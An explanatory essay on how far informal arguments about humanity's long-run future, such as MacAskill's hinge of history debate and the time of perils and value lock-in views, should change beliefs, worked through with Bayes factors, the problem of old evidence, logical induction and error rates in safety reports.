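# Can informal arguments about the long-run future justify large changes in belief?

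## The challenge to informal arguments, and how a Bayes factor measures evidence

Informal arguments about the long-run future use ordinary language and plausible-sounding premises to reach conclusions about what will happen to humanity over centuries or longer. Several have far-reaching conclusions, for instance that this century carries an unusually high risk of human extinction, or that people alive today can do more for the distant future than almost anyone born later. Charities and researchers who accept such a conclusion have reason to spend their money and time differently. How far should such an argument move a careful person who starts out thinking its conclusion very improbable?

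William MacAskill, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that these informal arguments should not change people's beliefs very much. He made the case in a September 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their resources, and again in a working paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He wrote that the evidence was "merely informal arguments". The arguments used no data, because they generally concerned future events. In general they did not extrapolate a trend or rest on a well-understood mechanism, such as a physical one. Critics, especially those outside the community that produced the arguments, had also done little to examine them in depth. He therefore found it hard to see why they should carry much more weight than one well-run randomised controlled trial (an experiment that assigns treatment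 by chance) whose result only just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance.

Each of the four missing things ordinarily helps to make an argument believable. Data can show that an argument is wrong. A man who suspects that his car is burning oil can reason from the car's age or check the dipstick every week for a month, and the readings count as evidence because they could have gone against him. A trend lets a forecaster extend a regularity by assuming only that whatever produced it is still at work. Parents who buy next winter's coat a size too large are relying on how their child has grown so far, not on a theory of growth. A mechanism can support a prediction when there is no record to extend. Because water expands as it freezes, we can predict that a full glass bottle will probably crack after a night in the freezer without testing that particular bottle. Outside critics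 find mistakes that an argument's supporters overlook or would rather not find, which is why a house buyer pays for their own survey even when the seller has already offered one.

An argument can work without some of these. For example, the prediction about the bottle needs no data on that bottle. MacAskill's complaint gets its force from the claim that all four are missing, or nearly so, at once.

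### What the arguments were meant to support

The conclusion MacAskill had in mind was the hinge of history claim, that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live, in a very long future. The phrase comes from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely in the next few centuries. MacAskill's version is bolder, since it singles out people alive now rather than the next few centuries. He also gave the idea a narrower sense, defining a person's influence as the expected good that a unit of resources can do if that person spends it directly instead of investing it. Influence on this definition depends partly on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer was not influential if they could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing that they could. The definition bears on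 whether donors should spend now or invest. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so a donor who cares equally about all generations needs a strong reason to spend today, and the hinge of history claim would provide one.

One argument for the claim is the time of perils view, named after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, the risk of human extinction is unusually high now and will later fall to a very low level. The dangerous period began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens may soon make it worse. Proponents expect that within a few centuries people will either have learned to control such technologies or have spread to other planets, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. The argument depends on the later fall in risk, because if the danger stayed high forever, humanity could not expect a long future,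 and preventing extinction this century would save much less. If the danger rose further, a later generation might be a better candidate for the hinge. People today must also be able to reduce the risk, since otherwise their time would not be influential, however dangerous it was.

The value lock-in view reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It holds that a coming technology, usually advanced AI, will let those who control it fix the values of the whole future. MacAskill associates it most closely with Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their version, people build a machine that can improve its own intelligence, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Within perhaps days or weeks, it is more capable than the rest of humanity combined. From then on, its goals determine what happens to every resource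 within reach, unless people have managed to control it, in which case their goals do. Almost everything that matters for the future would then depend on what happens in a few decades.

Doubt about the hinge of history claim also bears on these views, and so on concrete forecasts about machines and pathogens, because no statement can be more probable than something it implies. If value lock-in, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe it, implies that people near the present are the most influential ever, then anyone who finds the hinge of history claim incredible must also find their account of superintelligence incredible. MacAskill drew this conclusion, though he was less sure that the time of perils view strictly implies the hinge of history claim.

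### Odds and the Bayes factor

To say how much work an argument would have to do, one needs a measure of evidence. The standard one is easiest to use with odds. If a claim has probability p, its odds are p divided by 1 − p, so that a probability of 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9. The prior is the probability given to the claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The Bayes factor is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

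Bayes factor = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Bayes' rule then takes a very simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), the statistician I. J. Good credited the term "Bayes factor" to Alan Turing, who just called it the "factor".

If a claim has a prior probability of 1% and the evidence has a Bayes factor of 3, the prior odds of 1 to 99 become 3 to 99, or 1 to 33. That is a probability of 1 in 34, about 2.9%. For improbable claims, multiplying the odds by the Bayes factor is nearly the same as multiplying the probability by it. This approximation fails as the probability grows. Tripling a probability of 50%, for example, would give 150%, which is impossible.

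MacAskill asked what it would take to raise the probability of the hinge of history claim to 1 in 10. The prior was 1 in 100,000 in the 2019 post and 1 in 100 million in the working paper, both based on how many centuries or people the future might contain. Starting from 1 in 100,000, the odds have to rise from 1:99,999 to 1:9, which takes a Bayes factor of 99,999 ÷ 9, or about 11,000. Starting from 1 in 100 million, it takes about 11 million. MacAskill rounded these to 10,000 and 10 million. Harris, in *Summary*, a digest of the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, shows that the 10 million comes from dividing 1 in 10 by 1 in 100 million. That is a ratio of probabilities, but a Bayes factor is a ratio of odds. The difference is about a tenth and doesn't affect the argument.

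The table gives the posterior for each prior after evidence of several strengths.

| Prior | Factor 3 | Factor 100 | Factor 10,000 | Factor 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 50% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 9.1% |

A footnote in MacAskill's working paper misdefines the Bayes factor, which could mislead a reader who checks these sums. It divides the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That is the posterior odds, which equal the Bayes factor only when the prior odds are even, and here they are far from even. A posterior of 1 in 10 has odds of 1 to 9, so the footnote's definition would give a Bayes factor of about 0.11, not 10 million. The figures in the main text use the standard definition, so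 the error is confined to the footnote.

### The randomised trial as a yardstick

One of MacAskill's two reference points for judging how large 10 million is comes from the Cambridge scientist Harold Jeffreys, who classed evidence with a Bayes factor above 100 as "decisive". The label suits the top row of the table, where a factor of 100 turns a claim with a 1% prior into an even bet. But the same factor raises a claim with a prior of 1 in 100 million only to one in a million. Whether "decisive" evidence settles a question therefore depends on the prior.

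The other reference point is the trial with a p-value of 0.05, to which MacAskill assigned a Bayes factor of around 3. The number comes from *Redefine statistical significance* (2017), in which Benjamin, Berger and colleagues argued that scientists should demand stronger evidence before announcing discoveries. A p-value is the probability, if the treatment does nothing, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It includes the probability of more extreme results that did not occur, and it leaves out how probable the actual result would be if the treatment worked. Many people are therefore wrong to read 0.05 as odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the treatment.

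Suppose the measurements follow a normal distribution with a known spread, and the rival hypothesis is an effect of exactly zero. In a two-sided test, a result that just reaches p = 0.05 lies 1.96 standard errors from zero. The alternative most favourable to the treatment is that the true effect equals the one the trial measured. Under that alternative, the observed result is e^(1.96²/2), or 6.8, times as probable as it would be with no effect. A researcher who did not say in advance whether the treatment would help or harm has to divide the alternative equally between the two directions, which halves the figure to 3.4. This is an upper limit, because the alternative was chosen to fit the data. Benjamin and colleagues also tried alternatives that were not fitted to the data, such as an effect of the size researchers typically assume when they plan a study, and put the range at about 2.5 to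 3.4, which they call weak evidence.

So the 3 is sound on those assumptions, but it comes entirely from p = 0.05, not from the trial's randomisation. A badly run survey with the same p-value would give the same factor, though with far less reason to trust the formula's assumptions. A trial with a clearer outcome scores much higher. At p = 0.005, Benjamin and colleagues find a factor of 14 to 26. They also give a formula for the largest factor that a given p-value can support, 1 ÷ (−e × p × ln p), if the alternatives considered are single-peaked and centred on zero effect. At the threshold geneticists use when they search the whole genome, 5 in 100 million, the formula allows a factor of more than 400,000. To reach 11 million, a study would need a p-value of about 1.6 in a billion, which is very difficult but possible.

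Even an ordinary significant trial usually has a Bayes factor above 3, because most significant results do not land exactly on the threshold. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, measure the evidence that a significant result would provide, before anyone has seen the data, by dividing the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) by its rate of false alarms. With 80% power and the 0.05 threshold, this gives 16. MacAskill chose about the weakest result that a journal would still call positive, and then asked why an informal argument should be much stronger evidence. Many everyday observations are stronger, and some have a Bayes factor far larger than any trial's. MacAskill himself observes that anyone who watches a shuffled pack dealt face up can be reasonably confident of the exact order of the cards, which beforehand had a probability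 of about 1 in 10^68.

The evidential weight he says informal arguments would need, 3 million times that of the trial, is also less out of reach than it sounds, because Bayes factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials, each with a factor of 3, give a combined factor of over 14 million, enough to raise a claim's probability from 1 in 100 million to more than 1 in 10. Starting from 1 in 100,000, nine trials would be enough. But fifteen arguments from a few authors who read one another, share premises and worry about the same dangers are not independent, and a flaw in a shared premise undermines all of them. The shortage of outside criticism matters most here, because review by someone with different assumptions is one of the few ways to get even a roughly independent assessment of an argument about the future.

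The comparison with a trial therefore shows that a factor of 10 million is large and that a bare p = 0.05 falls far short of it. It does not show that an informal argument has a Bayes factor of about 3. MacAskill gave no calculation for that figure, and said that a full treatment would have to assess at length the arguments of Bostrom and of Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, who defends the time of perils view in *The Precipice*. In the 2019 post, MacAskill held that some broad considerations, including how early in history we live and how fast the economy is growing, should raise the probability of the hinge of history claim to between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the range made-up and unstable. Given his prior of 1 in 100,000, that implies a Bayes factor of between 100 and 1,000, well above 3. Some of those considerations draw on data, especially growth rates, so they are not purely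 informal. But the step from "growth is unusually fast" to "people now are unusually influential" is an argument in words, and MacAskill changed his estimate a great deal in response to it.

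## How learning an argument can change a probability

On the textbook account of Bayesian reasoning, informal arguments provide even less evidence than the weak trial MacAskill compared them with. An argument that contains no new observation only shows what follows from its reader's existing beliefs, and an ideal Bayesian reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. For such a reasoner, a purely informal argument has a Bayes factor of exactly 1, so it doesn't change any probabilities.

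Logical omniscience seems to follow from coherence, the basic rule of the Bayesian theory. A person's probabilities are coherent if they would never lead the person to accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible state of the world. Someone who gives a theorem of arithmetic a probability of 90% should be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the theorem is true. A theorem is true in every possible state of the world, so the seller is sure to lose 10 cents. Coherence therefore appears to require certainty about all of mathematics, including theorems that nobody has proved yet.

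Nobody knows all the logical consequences of their beliefs, as standard Bayesian theory requires. Garber pointed out in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that it is no more irrational to be ignorant of the smallest prime above a million than of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress, yet under the theory only ignorance of the prime makes a person incoherent. People also change their minds on hearing an argument, often rightly. If you ask a friend whether there are two Londoners, neither of them bald, with exactly the same number of hairs on their heads, the friend may well say that nobody could know. If you then point out that no head has as many as a million hairs, while London has about nine million people, the friend will see that there are far more people than possible numbers of hairs. The friend becomes certain without observing anything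 new, having already known both facts.

### Mercury's orbit

The philosopher Clark Glymour turned this oddity into an objection to Bayesian accounts of science in his book *Theory and Evidence* (1980). His best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. The planet's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves forward slightly every century. After astronomers had subtracted the pull of the other planets, Newton's theory could not account for the remaining movement of about 43 seconds of arc per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, did. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for more than half a century, but according to Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, Einstein's result supported the theory strongly, more than some new observations did.

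The Bayes factor does not allow for this. Einstein was already certain of the discrepancy, so for him its probability was 1 whether or not general relativity was true. The Bayes factor was therefore 1 divided by 1, which is 1, and his confidence in the theory should not have changed. Glymour called this conclusion absurd. By the same reasoning, Copernicus could not have used ancient observations as evidence for his theory, and Newton could not have used Kepler's laws as evidence for his. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

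Part of the problem is to explain why Mercury's orbit still supports general relativity today, when physicists have long since taken it into account. The part that matters for informal arguments is how Einstein's confidence could rise in 1915. Garber proposed that it rose because Einstein discovered that his theory implied the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, not because of the discrepancy itself. Einstein had not known of this implication when he first formulated the theory. A theorist who builds a theory to yield a known fact gains no confidence from finding that it does, because the theorist already knew it would.

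Informal arguments about the future use old evidence in the same way. Their readers already know that nuclear weapons exist and that the economy has grown fast by historical standards. Anything they learn from such an argument is about what those facts imply.

### Making room for logical discoveries

The statistician I. J. Good suggested that probabilities may change through thought alone. He called these evolving probabilities, and later dynamic probabilities, and in a 1977 paper he connected the idea with computer chess. A chess position determines who can force a win, but a player who calculates three moves further can rightly revise their estimate of who will win. Good and the philosopher Ian Hacking both proposed judging a person's coherence relative to what that person knows about logic, Hacking in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). By this standard, someone who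 gives an unproved theorem a probability of 90% makes no mistake, as long as they have no way of knowing that it is a theorem.

Garber found Good's account too loose. It requires a person who learns that a theory implies some evidence to adjust their probabilities until they are consistent again, but they can do that in many ways. Suppose they give the theory 40%, and give 30% to the theory and the evidence both being true. Once they know that the theory implies the evidence, these two numbers must be equal. They could lower the first to 30%, raise the second to 40%, or move both to 60%, and Good's account gives no reason to choose one of these over the others. The account also fails in the case of Mercury, because Einstein was already certain of the discrepancy in its orbit, so his two numbers were already equal and needed no adjustment.

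Garber proposed using the Bayesian method like a pocket calculator, for one problem at a time, instead of as the program of a robot scientist that knows every logical truth. The user enters only the sentences the problem needs, and one of them can be "this theory implies this evidence". That sentence has no internal structure in the calculation, so it can have a probability between 0 and 1, and the user can update by Bayes' rule on learning it. Garber also required that anyone certain of both the theory and the implication be certain of the evidence. He proved that a person can meet this requirement and remain coherent while unsure of almost every implication.

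In his numerical example, the evidence is certain from the start, and the theory and the implication each have a probability of 40%:

| | Theory true | Theory false |
|---|---|---|
| Theory implies the evidence | 30% | 10% |
| Theory does not imply the evidence | 10% | 50% |

Learning the implication removes the bottom row. The theory accounts for 30 points of the 40% that remains, so its probability rises from 40% to 75% without any new observation. The implication was 75% probable if the theory was true and about 17% probable if it was false. This gives a Bayes factor of 4.5, which is larger than MacAskill's figure for the trial.

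Garber noted that learning the implication raises the probability of the theory only if the implication is more probable given that the theory is true than given that it is false. If the top row of the table were 10% and 30%, and the bottom row 30% and 30%, the starting probabilities of the theory and the implication would be the same as before, but learning the implication would lower the theory's probability from 40% to 25%. A person might assign these probabilities if they thought that wrong theories in a field usually come from people who adjust them until they fit the known facts.

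### Repairs and objections

Garber proved that an increase is possible, but, as Sprenger complained, the proof gives no guidance on when to expect one. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, which appeared alongside Garber's paper, offered some conditions. The main one is that learning only that a theory either implies or contradicts some evidence should not make the theory less probable. Jeffrey's example was Newton, who was encouraged to find that his theory of gravitation had implications for the tides before he knew what they were.

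The philosopher John Earman showed that this condition rules out any theory that a person already thinks more probable than not, if the person also thinks the theory is equally likely to imply the evidence or to contradict it. Because the evidence is certain, the theory must be false if it contradicts the evidence, so all of its probability comes from the possibility that it implies the evidence. Learning that it does must then at least double the theory's probability, which is impossible if that probability was already above 50%. Sprenger also objected that precise consequences make a theory worth investigating but no more probable, and if anything give it more ways to be wrong.

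Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, later relaxed some of the standard assumptions. Both they and Sprenger allow the theory to explain the evidence without strictly implying it, which suits informal arguments because they seldom imply anything strictly. Sprenger also borrowed an idea from the philosopher Colin Howson, who would measure support by how far a person's odds would move if they did not yet know the evidence and then learned it. Pregel (2023), in *Reply to Sprenger’s “A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence”*, objected that Einstein did know about Mercury, and that the task was to explain how his confidence rose while he knew it.

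Garber's approach is still disputed. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that the 2015 repairs are either unsound or poorly motivated. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson rejected the whole approach, arguing that ordinary Bayesian theory can solve the problem without it. In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) proposed instead that a theory gains support as people become more confident that nothing else could explain the known facts.

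These writers agree that Einstein was entitled to become more confident, but disagree about how to represent the change. So an argument isn't worthless just because it brings no new data, and MacAskill was right to treat the strength of informal arguments as an open question. But Mercury is an especially favorable case. General relativity yielded a specific number with nothing left to adjust, and a false theory would be very unlikely to match it by chance, whereas an argument that this century is unusually important yields no such number.

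### A market in mathematical sentences

In another line of work, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley studied how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to check. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) explained in *Inductive Coherence* that coherent probabilities must give probability 1 to the output of any calculation that eventually ends, even one far too long to run. Such probabilities are no help to someone who wants to estimate the output because running the calculation would take too much time or computing power.

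*Logical Induction* (2016) replaces coherence with a test that a computer can pass. The test uses an imaginary market with a share for every mathematical sentence, which pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the computer sets a price for each share, and that price is the probability it gives the sentence, so 50 cents means 50%. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves theorems one after another. Very roughly, the computer passes if no trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. The traders are fairly fast computer programs, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

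The test has many consequences, because some trader can keep profiting from any lasting mistake. Suppose the theorems in a series follow an easily recognised pattern but take years to prove, and the computer prices each one at 50 cents. A trader who spots the pattern can keep buying and gain 50 cents with each proof. To pass the test, the computer has to raise its prices towards a dollar, often long before the proofs come. If it prices a sentence at 50 cents and its negation at 40, a trader can buy both for 90 cents, and the pair must be worth a dollar. According to *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), the market can count that gain without waiting for a proof, because it values shares in every world that is consistent by elementary logic. This also lets it give sensible prices to sentences that nobody can ever prove or disprove.

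*Logical Induction* presents an algorithm that passes the test and proves that it has the following properties. When the truth of the sentences in a series looks random, as with claims about distant digits of pi, the prices settle on the right frequency, which is about 10 cents for the claim that a given digit is 7. The algorithm also eventually has accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe it as placing strong trust in its own reasoning.

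This is good evidence that people can change a probability by thinking in a disciplined way. It helps much less with a particular argument about the future. The guarantees concern the long run. A trader can earn only a finite amount in a finite number of days, so a computer could post any prices for the first thousand days and still pass the test. The computer also learns from a steady supply of similar sentences that somebody eventually settles, whereas the hinge of history claim is a single claim that no one will settle soon.

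### Learning an implication and learning that an argument exists

A person who encounters a new argument may learn that certain premises imply a conclusion, or only that a convincing-looking argument for the conclusion exists. These two pieces of evidence can differ greatly in strength.

If the premises are certain, learning that they imply a conclusion makes the conclusion certain too, however improbable it seemed. The Bayes factor from learning this is infinite, because certain premises cannot imply a false conclusion. The friend who thought about Londoners' hair was in this position. A valid argument from certain premises can therefore overcome even a prior of 1 in 100 million, although in practice a person can always have misread the proof.

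How strongly an argument's existence supports its conclusion depends on the process that produced the argument. Suppose a patient who cannot judge medical reasoning hears a surgeon argue for an operation. If the surgeon makes this argument to 60% of patients who need the operation and 3% of those who do not, hearing it has a Bayes factor of 20. If a colleague makes the same argument to 95% of patients who need the operation and 80% of those who do not, hearing it from the colleague has a Bayes factor of about 1.2. The 3% and the 80% are false-positive rates, the probability that a convincing-looking argument for a claim would exist even if the claim were false.

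Learning a weak argument for a claim can even be a reason to doubt it. A job reference that praises only the candidate's punctuality is a reason not to hire them, since a referee with anything better to say would have said it. Similarly, if able people have spent years looking for a strong argument for a claim and found only a weak one, we should probably be somewhat less confident in the claim.

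Someone who reads an informal argument closely is somewhere in between. They can judge some steps for themselves, so they learn more than the patient does. But they cannot check "a machine that improves itself will soon outstrip humanity" the way they could check a step in a proof. They know only that it seems to follow, which is weaker evidence the more often they mistake invalid steps for valid ones. Writing down every doubtful step as a further premise makes the implication itself easy to check. The doubt remains, but it is then all in the premises, and a reader can assign probabilities to those.

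### An argument from three uncertain premises

Take a simplified version of the value lock-in view:

1. People now alive will build a machine more capable than the rest of humanity combined.
2. Whoever controls that machine will fix the values of the whole future, and people now alive can affect who that is.
3. Hardly anyone at any other time has a comparable chance to shape the future.

Together these premises imply that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. Suppose a reader gives the premises probabilities of 80%, 70% and 50% and regards them as independent, so the probability that all three are true is 28%. The reader gives the conclusion a probability of only 0.1%, having never connected it with the premises, and then sees that they imply it.

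The reader's probabilities are now inconsistent, because a conclusion cannot be less probable than a set of premises that implies it. The implication rules out the combination in which all three premises are true and the conclusion is false, which had almost all of the 28%. Under Bayes' rule, the reader removes that combination and scales up everything else in proportion. The conclusion becomes more probable, but stays well below 28%. The table shows the result for this reader and for another who started with 20% for the conclusion.

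| | Sceptical reader: before | Sceptical reader: after | Open-minded reader: before | Open-minded reader: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | 80% | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| Premise 2 | 70% | 58% | 70% | 61% |
| Premise 3 | 50% | 31% | 50% | 36% |
| All three premises | 28% | 0.04% | 28% | 7% |
| Conclusion | 0.1% | 0.14% | 20% | 26% |

The sceptical reader responds almost entirely by lowering their confidence in the premises, most of all in the weakest one. The argument has persuaded them that at least one premise is probably false. The Bayes factor for the conclusion is the same for both readers. It is 1 divided by the probability that at least one premise is false, which is 72% here, so the factor is about 1.4. Even if each premise had a probability of 99%, the factor would be only about 34, and the sceptical reader would give the conclusion a probability of 3%. Each premise would need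 a probability of 99.99% to bring them to 77%. MacAskill's lower prior calls for a factor of 11 million, which would require the probability that at least one premise is false to be about 1 in 11 million.

This calculation assumes that the reader was equally likely to discover the implication in every situation consistent with it. The Mercury example shows how that assumption can be wrong in a way that supports a theory, because the implication would have been a remarkable coincidence if general relativity had been false. There is no such coincidence here. The premises were chosen because they lead to the conclusion, and they would still lead to it if it were false.

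The calculation also assumes that the reader's 0.1% was a considered estimate. If it was an offhand guess, and the figures for the premises came from years of study, the reader should discard the guess and raise the conclusion's probability to at least 28%. Garber disliked this freedom in Good's account, but it seems right here, since the reader has discovered that their old numbers clashed and has to decide which to trust. MacAskill based his low prior on a count of future centuries or people rather than an offhand guess, and he used it against Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence as the sceptical reader would. A reader who trusts that account more than the count of future people has the same reason to reject the prior.

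## How the chance of error limits what an argument can show

Suppose that the surgeon who recommends an operation to 3% of the patients who don't need it also recommended it to every patient who does. The advice would have a Bayes factor of 1 ÷ 0.03, or about 33, and could not have a higher one. Every argument has a ceiling of this kind. If f is its false-positive rate, then:

Bayes factor = P(convincing argument, if the claim is true) ÷ f

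The numerator of this fraction is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the Bayes factor is at most 1/f. A more eloquent author cannot raise this limit and may lower it, because an eloquent author can also make a false claim convincing.

Let f be the chance that people would have found a convincing argument for a claim if it were false. Raising the claim's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 11,000, so f can be at most about 1 in 11,000. If the claim starts at 1 in 100 million, f can be at most about 1 in 11 million. Someone who hears an argument for such a claim and ends up at 1 in 10 must therefore think f is that small.

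### One false alarm in a hundred centuries

MacAskill used this ceiling in his 2019 post, in a second argument for his conclusion that did not depend on the comparison with a randomised trial. He assumed that people at the hinge of history would almost certainly have evidence that seemed to show it. He put the false-positive rate, f, at about 0.01, which would be right if people in just one of the past hundred centuries had strong-seeming evidence that they were at the hinge. He thought this was conservative because the early years of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars must have seemed so momentous, though his estimate would need to be checked against historical evidence. With f at 0.01, the Bayes factor is at most 100, so the probability of the hinge of history claim rises from 1 in 100,000 to at most about 1 in 1,000.

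Suppose that civilisation lasts 100,000 centuries and that one of them is the most influential. If 1% of the others also seem the most influential to the people living in them, about 1,000 centuries will seem so mistakenly and only one correctly. People who know only that their own century seems the most influential therefore have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

This count assumes that false alarms continue at the same rate for all 100,000 centuries, although the 1% comes from the first hundred. If people in the distant future understand history well enough to stop making the mistake, there might be only a few false alarms, all early. With ten in the first hundred centuries and none afterwards, the chance of being right would be 1 in 11. MacAskill argued in the same post that future people will understand far better than we do how to influence the long run, which makes a constant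 error rate a doubtful assumption. The rate may have been above his 0.01 in the past and still average far less than that over the whole of history.

A defender of the hinge of history claim might also object that nobody in the time of Moses could have pointed to nuclear weapons. The arguments people make today would have been very rare in other centuries, so their false-positive rate seems far below 0.01. But those arguments are also less probable if the claim is true, because the hinge could have come in another century and looked different. Describing the evidence in more detail lowers both probabilities in the Bayes factor, and it raises the factor only if the details are more typical of a real hinge than of a false alarm. The defender would have to show this for nuclear weapons by arguing about the weapons themselves.

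Doubt about f does little to raise the ceiling, because even a small chance that convincing arguments are easy to come by keeps it low. A reader who thinks f is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million has to average the two, which gives about 1 in 200 and a ceiling of about 200. To reach a factor of 11,000, the reader would have to be more than 99% sure that the 1 in 100 was wrong.

### Unlikely claims and fishy claims

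People rightly come to believe things that were extremely improbable beforehand, such as that a shuffled pack of cards is in a particular order, which had a prior probability of 1 in 10^68. Why should the hinge of history claim be treated differently?

MacAskill replied that the claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely. A claim is fishy if some explanation that is not wildly improbable would lead us to expect the same evidence without the claim being true. Suppose you deal what you believe is a shuffled pack, and it comes out in perfect order, with the clubs from two to ace, then the diamonds, and so on. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce this order as any particular jumble, but the order could also mean that nobody shuffled the pack. Even if you had thought there was only a one in a million chance that the pack was unshuffled and in exactly this order, that explanation would now be favoured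 by about 10^62 to 1. A jumble gives you no similar reason to doubt the shuffle, because no plausible alternative predicts that particular jumble. MacAskill credits the idea to the philosopher Paul Horwich, who wrote of "surprising" events in 1982.

For the hinge of history claim, the other explanation is that we reason badly about our own time. Present events are vivid, while we take past ones for granted and cannot picture future ones. MacAskill gives the example of Li Si, who advised the king of Qin in ancient China to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". The king united China, but his dynasty lasted only fifteen years. Motives can also bias us. MacAskill admits that he wants the world to do more about extinction risk, and that he and others who share this aim may overstate the danger without noticing. In the 2019 post, he wrote that he would have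 no such reason to distrust the conclusion that he lived in the 1,047th most influential century, since no familiar bias leads anyone to that number.

An argument's fishiness is the reason for thinking that its false-positive rate, f, is not tiny. A reader who lowers their confidence in the claim once for the fishiness and again for f counts the same weakness twice.

An anonymous commenter on MacAskill's post considered three explanations for why the hinge of history claim seems right, giving a prior of 0.001 to the claim being true, 0.1 to our living in a computer simulation, and 0.01 to the argument being wrong but convincing. MacAskill had suggested that later civilisations would be especially interested in simulating the most influential period of their past, much as historians today study the industrial revolution more than quieter times. If so, seeming to live at the hinge is evidence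 that we are in a simulation, where our actions probably matter much less for the long-run future. The commenter assumed that each explanation, if true, would be equally likely to make the claim seem right. The priors add up to 0.111, so observing that the claim does seem right multiplies each by about 9.

| Explanation | Before | After | After, leaving out simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
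| We live in a simulation | 10% | 90% | (left out) |
| A wrong argument looks convincing | 1% | 9% | 91% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the simulation. Without it, the probability of the claim reaches 9%, close to MacAskill's 1 in 10. Another commenter, a software engineer, thought the prior for a simulation should be extraordinarily low, and MacAskill was reluctant to move far towards it when a more ordinary explanation was that some arguments are weak. The model also assumes that people in a simulation would be as likely as people at the real hinge to think they were at the hinge. If only one simulation in ten were of a period like ours, the probability of the claim would end at about 5%.

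The prior matters even more. The commenter's prior of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times MacAskill's 1 in 100,000. Starting from MacAskill's prior, even the version without simulations raises the claim's probability only to about 1 in 1,000, because the chance of a wrong but convincing argument is still 1%.

### Safety reports and their hidden flaws

Informal arguments are not the only ones with a ceiling. Physicists can miscalculate, and a well-tested theory can fail where nobody has tested it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for reports that put the chance of a catastrophe extremely low. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. Then:

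P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The upright bar means "given that". A report can supply only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 too. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times larger than the figure in the report. So if the catastrophe did happen, the report's argument was almost certainly flawed.

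The same limit applies to arguments that there is no danger. If a flawed report would declare a dangerous experiment safe one time in 1,000, a favourable report has a Bayes factor of about 1,000 in favour of safety. It can reduce a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster to about one in a million, but no lower, however small the report's own estimate of the risk.

To estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues began with retractions. Journals in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treated this as a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed, because a paper can be seriously wrong without being retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature*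 and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, although most were rounding or copying mistakes.

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions would produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A 2008 analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano found no significant risk but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a probability below 10^-40 at a conference in Oxford. With a probability that small, the first half of the formula is negligible, and the answer depends entirely on the second half.

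Ord and colleagues asked how small the chance would have to be that a safety argument is flawed and disaster happens. Suppose society would accept an experiment that kills 1,000 people on average. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which they thought generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They said nobody had any real idea what that chance was. They didn't claim it was above 0.15%, but they said anyone who put it below that needed to give an argument.

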